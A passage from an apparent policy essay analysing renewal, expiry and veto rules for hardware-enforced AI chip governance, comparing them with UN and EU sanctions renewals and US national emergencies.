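Aarne and Petrie also consider accepting each approver's power to stop the whole industry. AI development could then continue only with the consent of all the major parties, which might be justified if its consequences could threaten humanity. They note that some people might even welcome it if two of three approvers threatened to withhold approval, because the two could press the third to share the benefits of AI more fairly or accept stricter safety rules.

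The extension rule determines who benefits from a deadlock. If extending the old ruleset requires unanimous approval, a deadlock stops the chips, which strengthens an approver that would rather pause AI development. If a majority can extend it, a deadlock keeps the old rules in force, which strengthens an approver that opposes stricter ones. A government that wants a strong means of slowing AI should therefore prefer unanimous extension, and one that fears losing its data centres should prefer a rule that makes extension easy.

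A veto over everything that runs on AI chips would be hard to defend, because one government could interrupt services that other countries depend on. Aarne and Petrie think a veto is more feasible if it covers only chips used for AI research and development, while chips that serve users fall back to a baseline. A refusal would then do less harm, so it would be less useful for extracting concessions. But an approver that has secretly freed its own development chips could still stop its rivals' research. The case for the veto therefore depends on no government being able to secretly break the locks on large numbers of chips.

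### How short lifetimes increase the risk of a lapse

A short lifetime gives the approvers more chances to fail. If each renewal fails with probability f, the chance of at least one lapse in m renewals is

1 − (1 − f)^m.

The table uses a 2% chance that a renewal fails, which is about the rate when four of five approvers must approve and each misses one renewal in 20. A renewal counts as failed only if no attempt succeeds before the deadline.

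| Lifetime | Renewals a year | Chance of a lapse within a year | Chance of a lapse within four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 4 | 7.8% | 27.6% |
| One month | 12 | 21.5% | 62.1% |
| One week | 52 | 65.0% | 98.5% |

To keep the yearly risk at 7.8% with monthly renewals, the approvers would have to reduce the failure rate from 2% to about 0.67%.

These figures hold only if each renewal fails independently of the others, and real failures are often linked. A diplomatic crisis that lasts six months would block at least one renewal under any of these schedules, so switching from three-month to one-month lifetimes wouldn't increase that risk, though more renewals in a row would fail. A two-day equipment fault causes a lapse only if it coincides with a deadline, so more frequent deadlines do increase the risk from such faults. Deliberate refusals follow neither pattern, because an approver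 can wait for the renewal at which its rivals have most to lose.

The same probability is much more serious for chips that lapse to open, because a late renewal is unlikely to bring them back under the restriction. Based on the table's figures, a restriction with a three-month lifetime would have a 27.6% chance of ending permanently within four years. With weekly renewals, it would almost certainly end by accident in that time.

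### When the power to make rules expires

An authority can keep its power after one of its rules has ended. *Resourced Authority* treats whoever holds the key that signs licences as the governing authority. If a ruleset ends on 1 April but the approvers keep their keys and the chips still accept updates, the approvers can sign a new ruleset on 2 April. Holders of locked chips would have to load it, while holders of freed chips could ignore it. The authority could still have the new rules installed on chips that haven't left the factory.

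Designers could make the approvers' authority temporary by putting an end date on their keys. Petrie and Aarne don't include one in their description of the update process. For example, the guarantee processor might reject anything signed with those keys once its own clock reached 1 January 2031. It couldn't rely on the date written in a message, because an approver can write any date. It would also have to reject any ruleset or licence that outlasted the keys. Otherwise, the approvers could sign a 20-year ruleset on the last day and govern the chips until the end of 2050. If the manufacturer can replace the firmware on its own, its signing key needs the same end date.

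Someone might still be able to move the date when the approvers' keys expire. If an ordinary update could both extend the keys and change the list of approvers, any four of the five approvers could prolong their own authority and remove the fifth in the same file. Requiring all five signatures for such changes would protect the fifth approver, but it would also let that approver end everyone's authority by refusing to sign an extension.

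An outside body, such as a conference of the treaty's signatories, could hold a separate key for extensions. This would stop the approvers from renewing their own power, but the conference would then control extensions, and its key would need an end date too. The only way to avoid an endless series of keys is to fix the date in the hardware so that nobody can extend it.

If the authority's licensing power were set to end after 2031, chips that lock without a valid licence would then become useless unless they also changed how they behaved. They could lock whenever a licence lapsed before the end date, then run freely afterwards. But the clock would have to resist tampering in both directions, because a holder could set it back to prolong a licence or forward to escape the authority.

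Some designs make it even harder to change or end the authority. In Petrie's embedded off-switch, the authority's public key is part of the circuit, so nobody can configure the key wrongly, but no update could replace it either. The authority could give up its power by destroying the matching private key, but nobody could prove that no copy survived, and chips that need licences would never run again. Petrie also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage if one is stolen, which would allow authority over each batch to end separately.

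The group that approves renewals could change its members without altering the chip if the members shared one private key. NIST (2019), the US standards institute, describes threshold cryptography, in which several parties each compute part of a signature without revealing their share of the key or ever assembling the whole key. The chip checks the finished signature against a single public key, so the approvers could issue new shares to new members. But former members who kept enough of their old shares could still sign together, and the chip would accept their signature even though their authority had ended.

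### States, companies and owners without a vote

Aarne and Petrie expect the approvers to be major powers or blocs, and accept that smaller states may then see little reason to cooperate. They suggest giving a bloc of such states one collective approval. If the bloc had 30 members and decided by majority, 16 could decide for all 30, and no single member could block a renewal.

Weighted votes would allow finer distinctions between parties. Some multinational companies might have enough influence to negotiate a vote for themselves. Suppose two major states have three votes each, a bloc of smaller states has two, and two companies have one each. If a ruleset needs eight of the ten votes, three are enough to block it. Either major state can block it alone, the bloc needs a company's help, and the two companies can't block it together. Aarne and Petrie put the number of votes needed to block at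 n − k, which is one too few. Here that would be two votes, and the other eight could still pass the ruleset.

Major states will probably insist on enough votes to block new rules. If a state couldn't block them, the others could agree on a ruleset that slowed a type of chip or model used mainly by that state, perhaps to make it share its technology. But some states might accept this risk because the same power could be used to check any country that became too powerful, particularly if they didn't know which country that would be.

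Countries without a vote may have little choice about joining. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that only states judged compliant should be able to import the most advanced chips. It argues that once such a system existed, even states that hadn't agreed with it would have a reason to take part, because they would want to keep their supply. Gomes describes a related US policy, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, since rescinded, which capped the total computing power that particular countries and companies could acquire.

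Gomes suggests that development banks could pay for governed chips in poorer countries' health systems, farm advice services and schools. If those chips locked at expiry, a dispute among the approvers could interrupt all three services in countries that had no part in it. A generous baseline would probably be worth more to these countries than a small share of the vote.

Licences give an authority more power over individual owners than rulesets do, because it can refuse a licence to one owner. Al Ramiah and colleagues list possible grounds for refusal, such as a chip's move to a prohibited country, its link to a banned organisation, or new export controls. An owner who bought chips legally could therefore lose the use of them if a government later changed its policy.

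Aarne and Petrie would limit this power by letting any of several major states sign a licence. An owner's chips would then stop only if all of those states refused. But a single lenient state could license chips that the others wanted to stop, including smuggled ones. Petrie and colleagues mention a stricter alternative, which is to require signatures from a majority or all of a group of governments. That would make it easier to stop smuggled chips, but also easier to shut out an unpopular company.

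If chips become unrestricted when a rule expires, a company that owns them and wants the rule to end only has to persuade enough approvers not to sign the renewal. When renewal needs four of five governments, persuading two is enough, whereas repealing a permanent rule would require persuading four.

*Resourced Authority* would give votes to the people an AI agent affects, provided someone had verified that each voter was a distinct human. Voters spend a special currency for or against letting the agent run. The system takes the square root of each contribution, adds the roots on each side and squares the total, so that many small contributors can outweigh one large one. Five supporters who contribute 4 each score (5 × 2)² = 100, while one objector who contributes 36 scores 36. Support must also reach a minimum, which makes it harder for a small group to take control.

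The model is meant for agents whose effects are reversible and fall on an identifiable community, such as an agent that allocates a city's resources. It excludes catastrophic harm, so it wouldn't suit a limit on the largest training runs. But it also recommends that halting an agent should begin with a pause and a fair review, not an instant shutdown. Chip owners could have a similar right to a hearing before their licences ran out, though an authority that feared an imminent disaster might refuse to wait.

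## What happened when international bodies had to renew their own measures

No group of governments has yet had to renew a rule on AI chips, but governments have often had to renew sanctions and other joint measures. A UN Security Council resolution needs votes from nine of the Council's 15 members, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) can veto it. Because a renewal can fail in so many ways, it matters a lot what happens to a measure when the Council adopts nothing.

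### Iraq: sanctions that one country could prolong

In August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the UN Security Council imposed a near-total trade embargo on Iraq with no end date. After the war, it required Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction and long-range missiles. Even if Iraq complied, the embargo would continue until the Council agreed to lift it, and any permanent member could veto that decision. International lawyers call this power to keep an old measure in force a "reverse veto".

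The UN Security Council held compulsory reviews of Iraq's compliance at regular intervals. But according to MERIP's *The Politics of Consensus in the Gulf* (2000), its procedures made sanctions far easier to keep than to lift, because the sanctions continued whenever members failed to agree. American leaders said more than once that they wouldn't lift the embargo while Saddam Hussein ruled Iraq, a condition that went beyond the Council's demands. The embargo lasted until May 2003, after an American-led invasion had removed him.

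Members discussed the question again at the reviews, but what would happen if they disagreed stayed the same. The same would be true if approvers met every 90 days to discuss a permanent chip ruleset. The meetings might be useful, but approvers who wanted to keep the ruleset would never need to win a vote.

### Syria: aid that one country could stop

In July 2014, the UN Security Council authorised UN agencies to deliver aid from neighbouring countries to parts of Syria outside the government's control, without the government's consent. This mandate always had an end date. A draft resolution that the Council considered in July 2023 lists the earlier decisions, including ten renewals in nine years (UN Security Council, 2023).

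| Decision | Length of mandate | Border crossings |
|---|---|---|
| July 2014 | 180 days | 4 |
| Five renewals, December 2014 to December 2018 | 12 months each | 4 |
| January 2020 | 6 months | 2 |
| July 2020 | 12 months | 1 |
| July 2021 | 6 months, then 6 more after a UN report | 1 |
| July 2022 | 6 months | 1 |
| January 2023 | 6 months | 1 |

Russia, the Syrian government's ally, could have ended the mandate at any of these renewals, but for the first five years it let it continue with all four crossings. By 2020, the government had retaken much of the country and had less to lose from a closure. Russia and China then vetoed several drafts that would have kept more crossings open, and the other members accepted the loss of some crossings to keep the rest. The shorter mandates also gave Russia more chances to bargain.

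The mandate expired on 10 July 2023. Brazil and Switzerland had drafted a renewal and cut it to nine months as a compromise. Russia vetoed their draft on 11 July, with 13 members in favour and China abstaining, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Two Draft Resolutions Aimed at Renewing Cross-Border Humanitarian Operations*. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2023) adds that Russia's own six-month draft got only two votes.

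Russia wanted more aid to cross the front lines inside Syria, which would give the Syrian government control over the shipments. It also said it would refuse even a brief extension unless the Council accepted its six-month proposal, according to PBS's *UN ends aid to northwest Syria from Turkey after Security Council fails*. Russia was seven votes short of passing that proposal, but it could still shut down the operation. It had much less to lose from a closure than the members who wanted the aid to continue.

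The General Assembly's president said in a debate that the remaining crossing, Bab al-Hawa, had carried 85% of the UN's aid to the area (United Nations, *In Meeting Following Russian Federation's Veto of Cross-Border Aid Text, General Assembly*). When reporters asked whether Syria would allow other deliveries to continue, Russia's ambassador replied, "It's in their hands" (Cyprus Mail, *Russian veto signals end of Turkey-based UN aid operation in Syria*, 2023). In August, the Syrian government agreed to let the UN use Bab al-Hawa for six months, and it later extended this permission.

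The expiry date therefore shifted power first to Russia, which could demand changes at each deadline, and then to the Syrian government. Once the mandate had lapsed, that government decided whether aid could enter and for how long.

Russia could bargain like an approver that has secretly unlocked its own chips, but it didn't need a secret advantage. An approver with few restricted chips could also bargain this way openly.

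### North Korea: sanctions without their inspectors

The Council has had sanctions on North Korea since 2006, with no end date. In 2009, it added a panel of eight experts to investigate whether countries were complying, and the panel's mandate needed regular renewal.

In March 2024, Russia tried to put an end date on the sanctions as well, proposing that the Council would have to renew them every year (Security Council Report, 2024). China also wanted the sanctions committee to report to the Council every 120 days instead of every 90, which would have meant fewer meetings. Most members opposed most of these changes, and the final draft left them out.

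Russia then vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate, although it had agreed to earlier renewals. The draft resolution would have extended the panel until 30 April 2025, according to the United Nations record. Thirteen members voted in favour, Russia voted against and China abstained (Lederer 2024, Associated Press). Western governments accused Russia of trying to hide its purchases of North Korean weapons for the war in Ukraine.

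Russia couldn't end the sanctions, because the United States, Britain or France would have vetoed a resolution lifting them. But the panel of UN experts that reported on violations needed a new resolution to continue, so Russia could end the monitoring with its own veto. The sanctions stayed in force after the panel ended.

The United States said it would look for another way to monitor compliance, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*. In October 2024, the United States and ten other countries set up their own monitoring team outside the UN. The team can publish evidence, but it has no mandate from the Council, and neither Russia nor China belongs to it.

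A chip agreement could likewise keep its rules but lose its inspectors if the rules were permanent and the inspectors needed a new mandate every year. An approver that wanted to hide something could refuse to renew that mandate. Petrie and Aarne's audit-based version of licensing offers some protection, because the licences would stop when the auditors' mandate ended. An approver that blocked the audits would eventually shut down its own licensed chips.

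### Iran: a deadlock that brought sanctions back

Diplomats designed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran so that a deadlock in the UN Security Council would restore the sanctions it had lifted. Under this process, called "snapback", a party to the deal could notify the Council of a serious breach. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, and if it didn't, they returned automatically (UN News, 2025).

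Russia and China could veto new sanctions on Iran, but under this arrangement they could not use a veto to stop the old sanctions from returning, because that required a resolution to pass. Britain, France or the United States could veto that resolution and so bring the sanctions back. The Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* describes the process as one that "cannot be blocked".

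On 28 August 2025, Britain, France and Germany started the process to restore UN sanctions on Iran. On 19 September, a resolution to continue the sanctions relief got four votes, from Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia. Nine members voted against it and two abstained, according to the United Nations record, so it would have failed even without a veto. Russia and China then proposed a six-month delay. That also got only four votes, and the sanctions were due to return at midnight GMT on 28 September, according to Reuters' *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails at UN* (2025).

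The three European governments had offered to postpone snapback if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its obligations to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and dealt with its stock of highly enriched uranium. The Arms Control Association reports that the Europeans accused Iran of not engaging seriously, while Iran's foreign minister said it had made "good and doable proposals". The automatic process restored the sanctions but couldn't make Iran cooperate with inspectors. Iran responded by announcing that it would suspend its latest agreement with the IAEA.

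The timing of the dispute also depended heavily on another end date, because the snapback procedure itself was due to expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect. The process took 30 days, so the European governments had to start it by mid-September. Their offer to Iran included moving this expiry date. Approvers whose signing keys are about to expire might similarly impose a strict ruleset while they still can.

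Chip designers can't copy the snapback procedure directly, because it begins with a complaint, which a chip's holder could block. An expiring licence needs no complaint, but it makes every law-abiding holder depend on regular renewals. Iran's sanctions relief, by contrast, would have continued if nobody had reported a breach.

### How the European Union removed a renewal date

The European Union's main economic sanctions on Russia last six months at a time, and all 27 member states must agree to renew them. From 2014 to 2025 they did so every time, but Hungary used several deadlines to seek concessions. In January 2025, it held out until the European Commission, the EU's executive, gave assurances about Hungary's energy supplies. In March, it demanded that the EU remove several people from a related sanctions list, which also needed unanimous renewal. The other governments agreed to remove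 four.

These concessions were small, and the sanctions survived. The dispute became more serious when EU leaders considered using frozen Russian central bank assets to finance a loan to Ukraine. Roughly €210 billion was frozen in the EU, according to the Kyiv Independent's *EU indefinitely freezes Russian assets, moving closer to financial lifeline for Ukraine* (2025), and Hungary or Slovakia could have ended the freeze by refusing a renewal. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes the fear that a single veto would force the EU to return the assets to Russia. Belgium was particularly worried because a Belgian financial institution held most of the money.

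On 12 December 2025, the EU adopted a separate ban on transferring the assets. It used Article 122, a treaty provision for economic emergencies that requires only a qualified majority, meaning at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. NV's *EU freezes Russian central bank assets indefinitely* (2025), citing Reuters, reports that governments hoped the open-ended freeze would help win Belgium's support for the loan.

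*Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (Council of the European Union, 2025), which contains the ban, repeatedly calls it temporary but gives no end date. The ban ends when three conditions are met: Russia stops its war, it pays Ukraine enough reparations to rebuild without economic harm to the EU, and its actions no longer seriously threaten the EU's economy. The Commission must review the ban by 31 December 2026 and every 12 months after that. As with the Iraq sanctions, the ban continues whatever the review finds, unless EU governments amend it.

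| | Six-monthly renewal | Ban of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| If governments can't agree | The freeze ends | The freeze continues |
| Who can end it | Any one of 27 governments, by refusing to renew | A qualified majority of governments, on a proposal from the Commission |
| Who can keep it going | All 27 governments together | The Commission, by proposing nothing, or enough governments to block the majority |

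The change took away Hungary's power to end the freeze and gave the freeze's supporters a weaker form of the reverse veto. The EU's other sanctions on Russia still needed unanimous renewal.

The legal basis is disputed. The regulation justifies using an economic emergency power by citing the war's costs to the EU's economy and warning that Russia could use the returned money for sabotage and drone incursions. *From Security to Economics* (2025), published on the German-based law blog Verfassungsblog, argues that the ban is really foreign policy and that the EU exceeded its powers. It describes the freeze as effectively permanent and warns that the legal weakness could make the assets unreliable security for the €90 billion loan that the EU later agreed for Ukraine.

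Hungary had a legal right to refuse renewal, but that right mattered much less once other governments found a procedure that didn't need its consent. Approvers determined to keep a chip restriction would also look for a way around a refusal, such as new firmware that changes whose signatures the chip accepts. An end date protects a dissenting approver only if the others have no such alternative.

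A chip would also have trouble with the EU's three conditions, because it can't determine whether a war has ended or reparations are sufficient. Designers could program it to accept signed statements that the conditions had been met, but then the signers would decide when the restriction ended.

### American emergencies that rarely end

American presidents can declare national emergencies, which give them extra powers, such as freezing foreign property. In 1973, a Senate committee found four outdated emergencies still in force, including one from 1933, as Little recounts in a history of these powers. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. The Act ends each emergency after a year by default, according to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*.

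A president can prevent this by publishing a short notice, without anyone else's agreement. The Federation of American Scientists (2021) counted 38 emergencies in effect in February 2021, and The Preamble's title gives a later total of 48. The Brennan Center for Justice's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists at least 44 that the president renewed between July 2025 and June 2026. Twenty-four of those 44 were more than ten years old.

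The oldest US national emergency still in effect was declared during the Iranian hostage crisis in November 1979, and the president renewed it in November 2025. Another was declared in 2003 to protect Iraqi property after the American invasion. The Brennan Center records that a 2014 order ended its substantive provisions but left the emergency in place, and the president renewed it in May 2026.

Some emergencies do end. The one declared for swine flu in 2009 seems to have lapsed, as the Brennan Center found no sign that anybody renewed or formally ended it, and Congress ended the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023. But to end an emergency, Congress usually needs either the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override a veto. In 2019, it voted twice to end an emergency at the Mexican border, and President Trump vetoed both resolutions.

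Presidents have also declared emergencies to get around other laws' end dates. The Brennan Center lists six emergencies called "Continuation of Export Control Regulations", declared between 1983 and 2001. These declarations kept export controls in force after the law behind them had expired. The president renewed the most recent one in August 2025.

The yearly end date does little to limit presidents because they can renew the power they want alone. A single government or close alliance with enough keys to renew a chip ruleset would be in much the same position. Shortening the ruleset's lifetime or requiring more frequent notices would not change that.

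### How states get around a lapse that chips would enforce

Governments can disagree about whether a measure is still in force, and each can act on its own view. Before the Iran sanctions returned, an analyst warned that some countries might enforce them while others rejected them, according to The National's *UN Security Council votes to reimpose 'snapback' sanctions on Iran* (2025). Russia and its allies had already argued that the European governments had no right to start the process of restoring the sanctions, and Russia and China later refused to recognise the result.

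A similar dispute had arisen in 2020. The United States had left the nuclear deal two years earlier but claimed that it could still trigger snapback. Most of the Council disagreed, and when the United States announced that the sanctions were back, other governments carried on as before.

A chip applies its end date even if governments are still arguing about whether a renewal was lawful. This makes an end date on a chip much stronger than one in a resolution. A government that objected to a lapse would have to defeat the hardware, because refusing to recognise the lapse would have no effect.

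The analyst also thought that ambiguity might help prevent a war. If Iran and its partners denied that the sanctions had returned, Iran might feel less need to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a step that could provoke Israel. The owner of a locked data centre would find it much harder to deny that anything had happened.

People can also overlook a lapse. A second US emergency over Iran, declared in 1995, "technically lapsed" for two months in 2018, according to the Brennan Center. The president renewed it in January 2017 but not again until March 2018. The later notice continued the emergency, which remains in force. A chip with a one-year ruleset would have acted as soon as the renewal date passed.

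The Security Council also missed several deadlines for its Syria aid mandate, renewing it one day after expiry in July 2020 and two days after expiry in July 2022, and holding its final vote in 2023 a day after the deadline. Aid convoys could wait a day or two for a decision. Chips that lock at expiry would also recover once the renewal arrived, but every data centre would be stopped until then. If the restriction instead lifted at expiry, a renewal signed two days late might never take effect.

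A permanent ruleset would also be much harder to disobey if secure chips enforced it. The embargo on Iraq formally stayed in force because of the reverse veto, but by 2001 several governments had allowed flights to Baghdad despite objections from the United States and Britain, and Iraq was smuggling oil through its neighbours. Supporters of a permanent ruleset would consider stricter enforcement an advantage, but governments that came to see the rule as a mistake would lose one of the ways states have escaped bad agreements.

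The voting governments were also mostly deciding on measures that affected other countries. Iraq, North Korea and Iran were under the sanctions and had no veto, and Russia's aid supplies didn't depend on the Syrian crossings. Under a joint chip scheme, the approvers' own data centres would be subject to the rules. If an approver refused to renew a locking ruleset, its own chips would normally stop working within 90 days, and Russia never faced a consequence like that in Syria. This should make refusals rarer than in the Council, as long as each approver depends on the chips it would be stopping.
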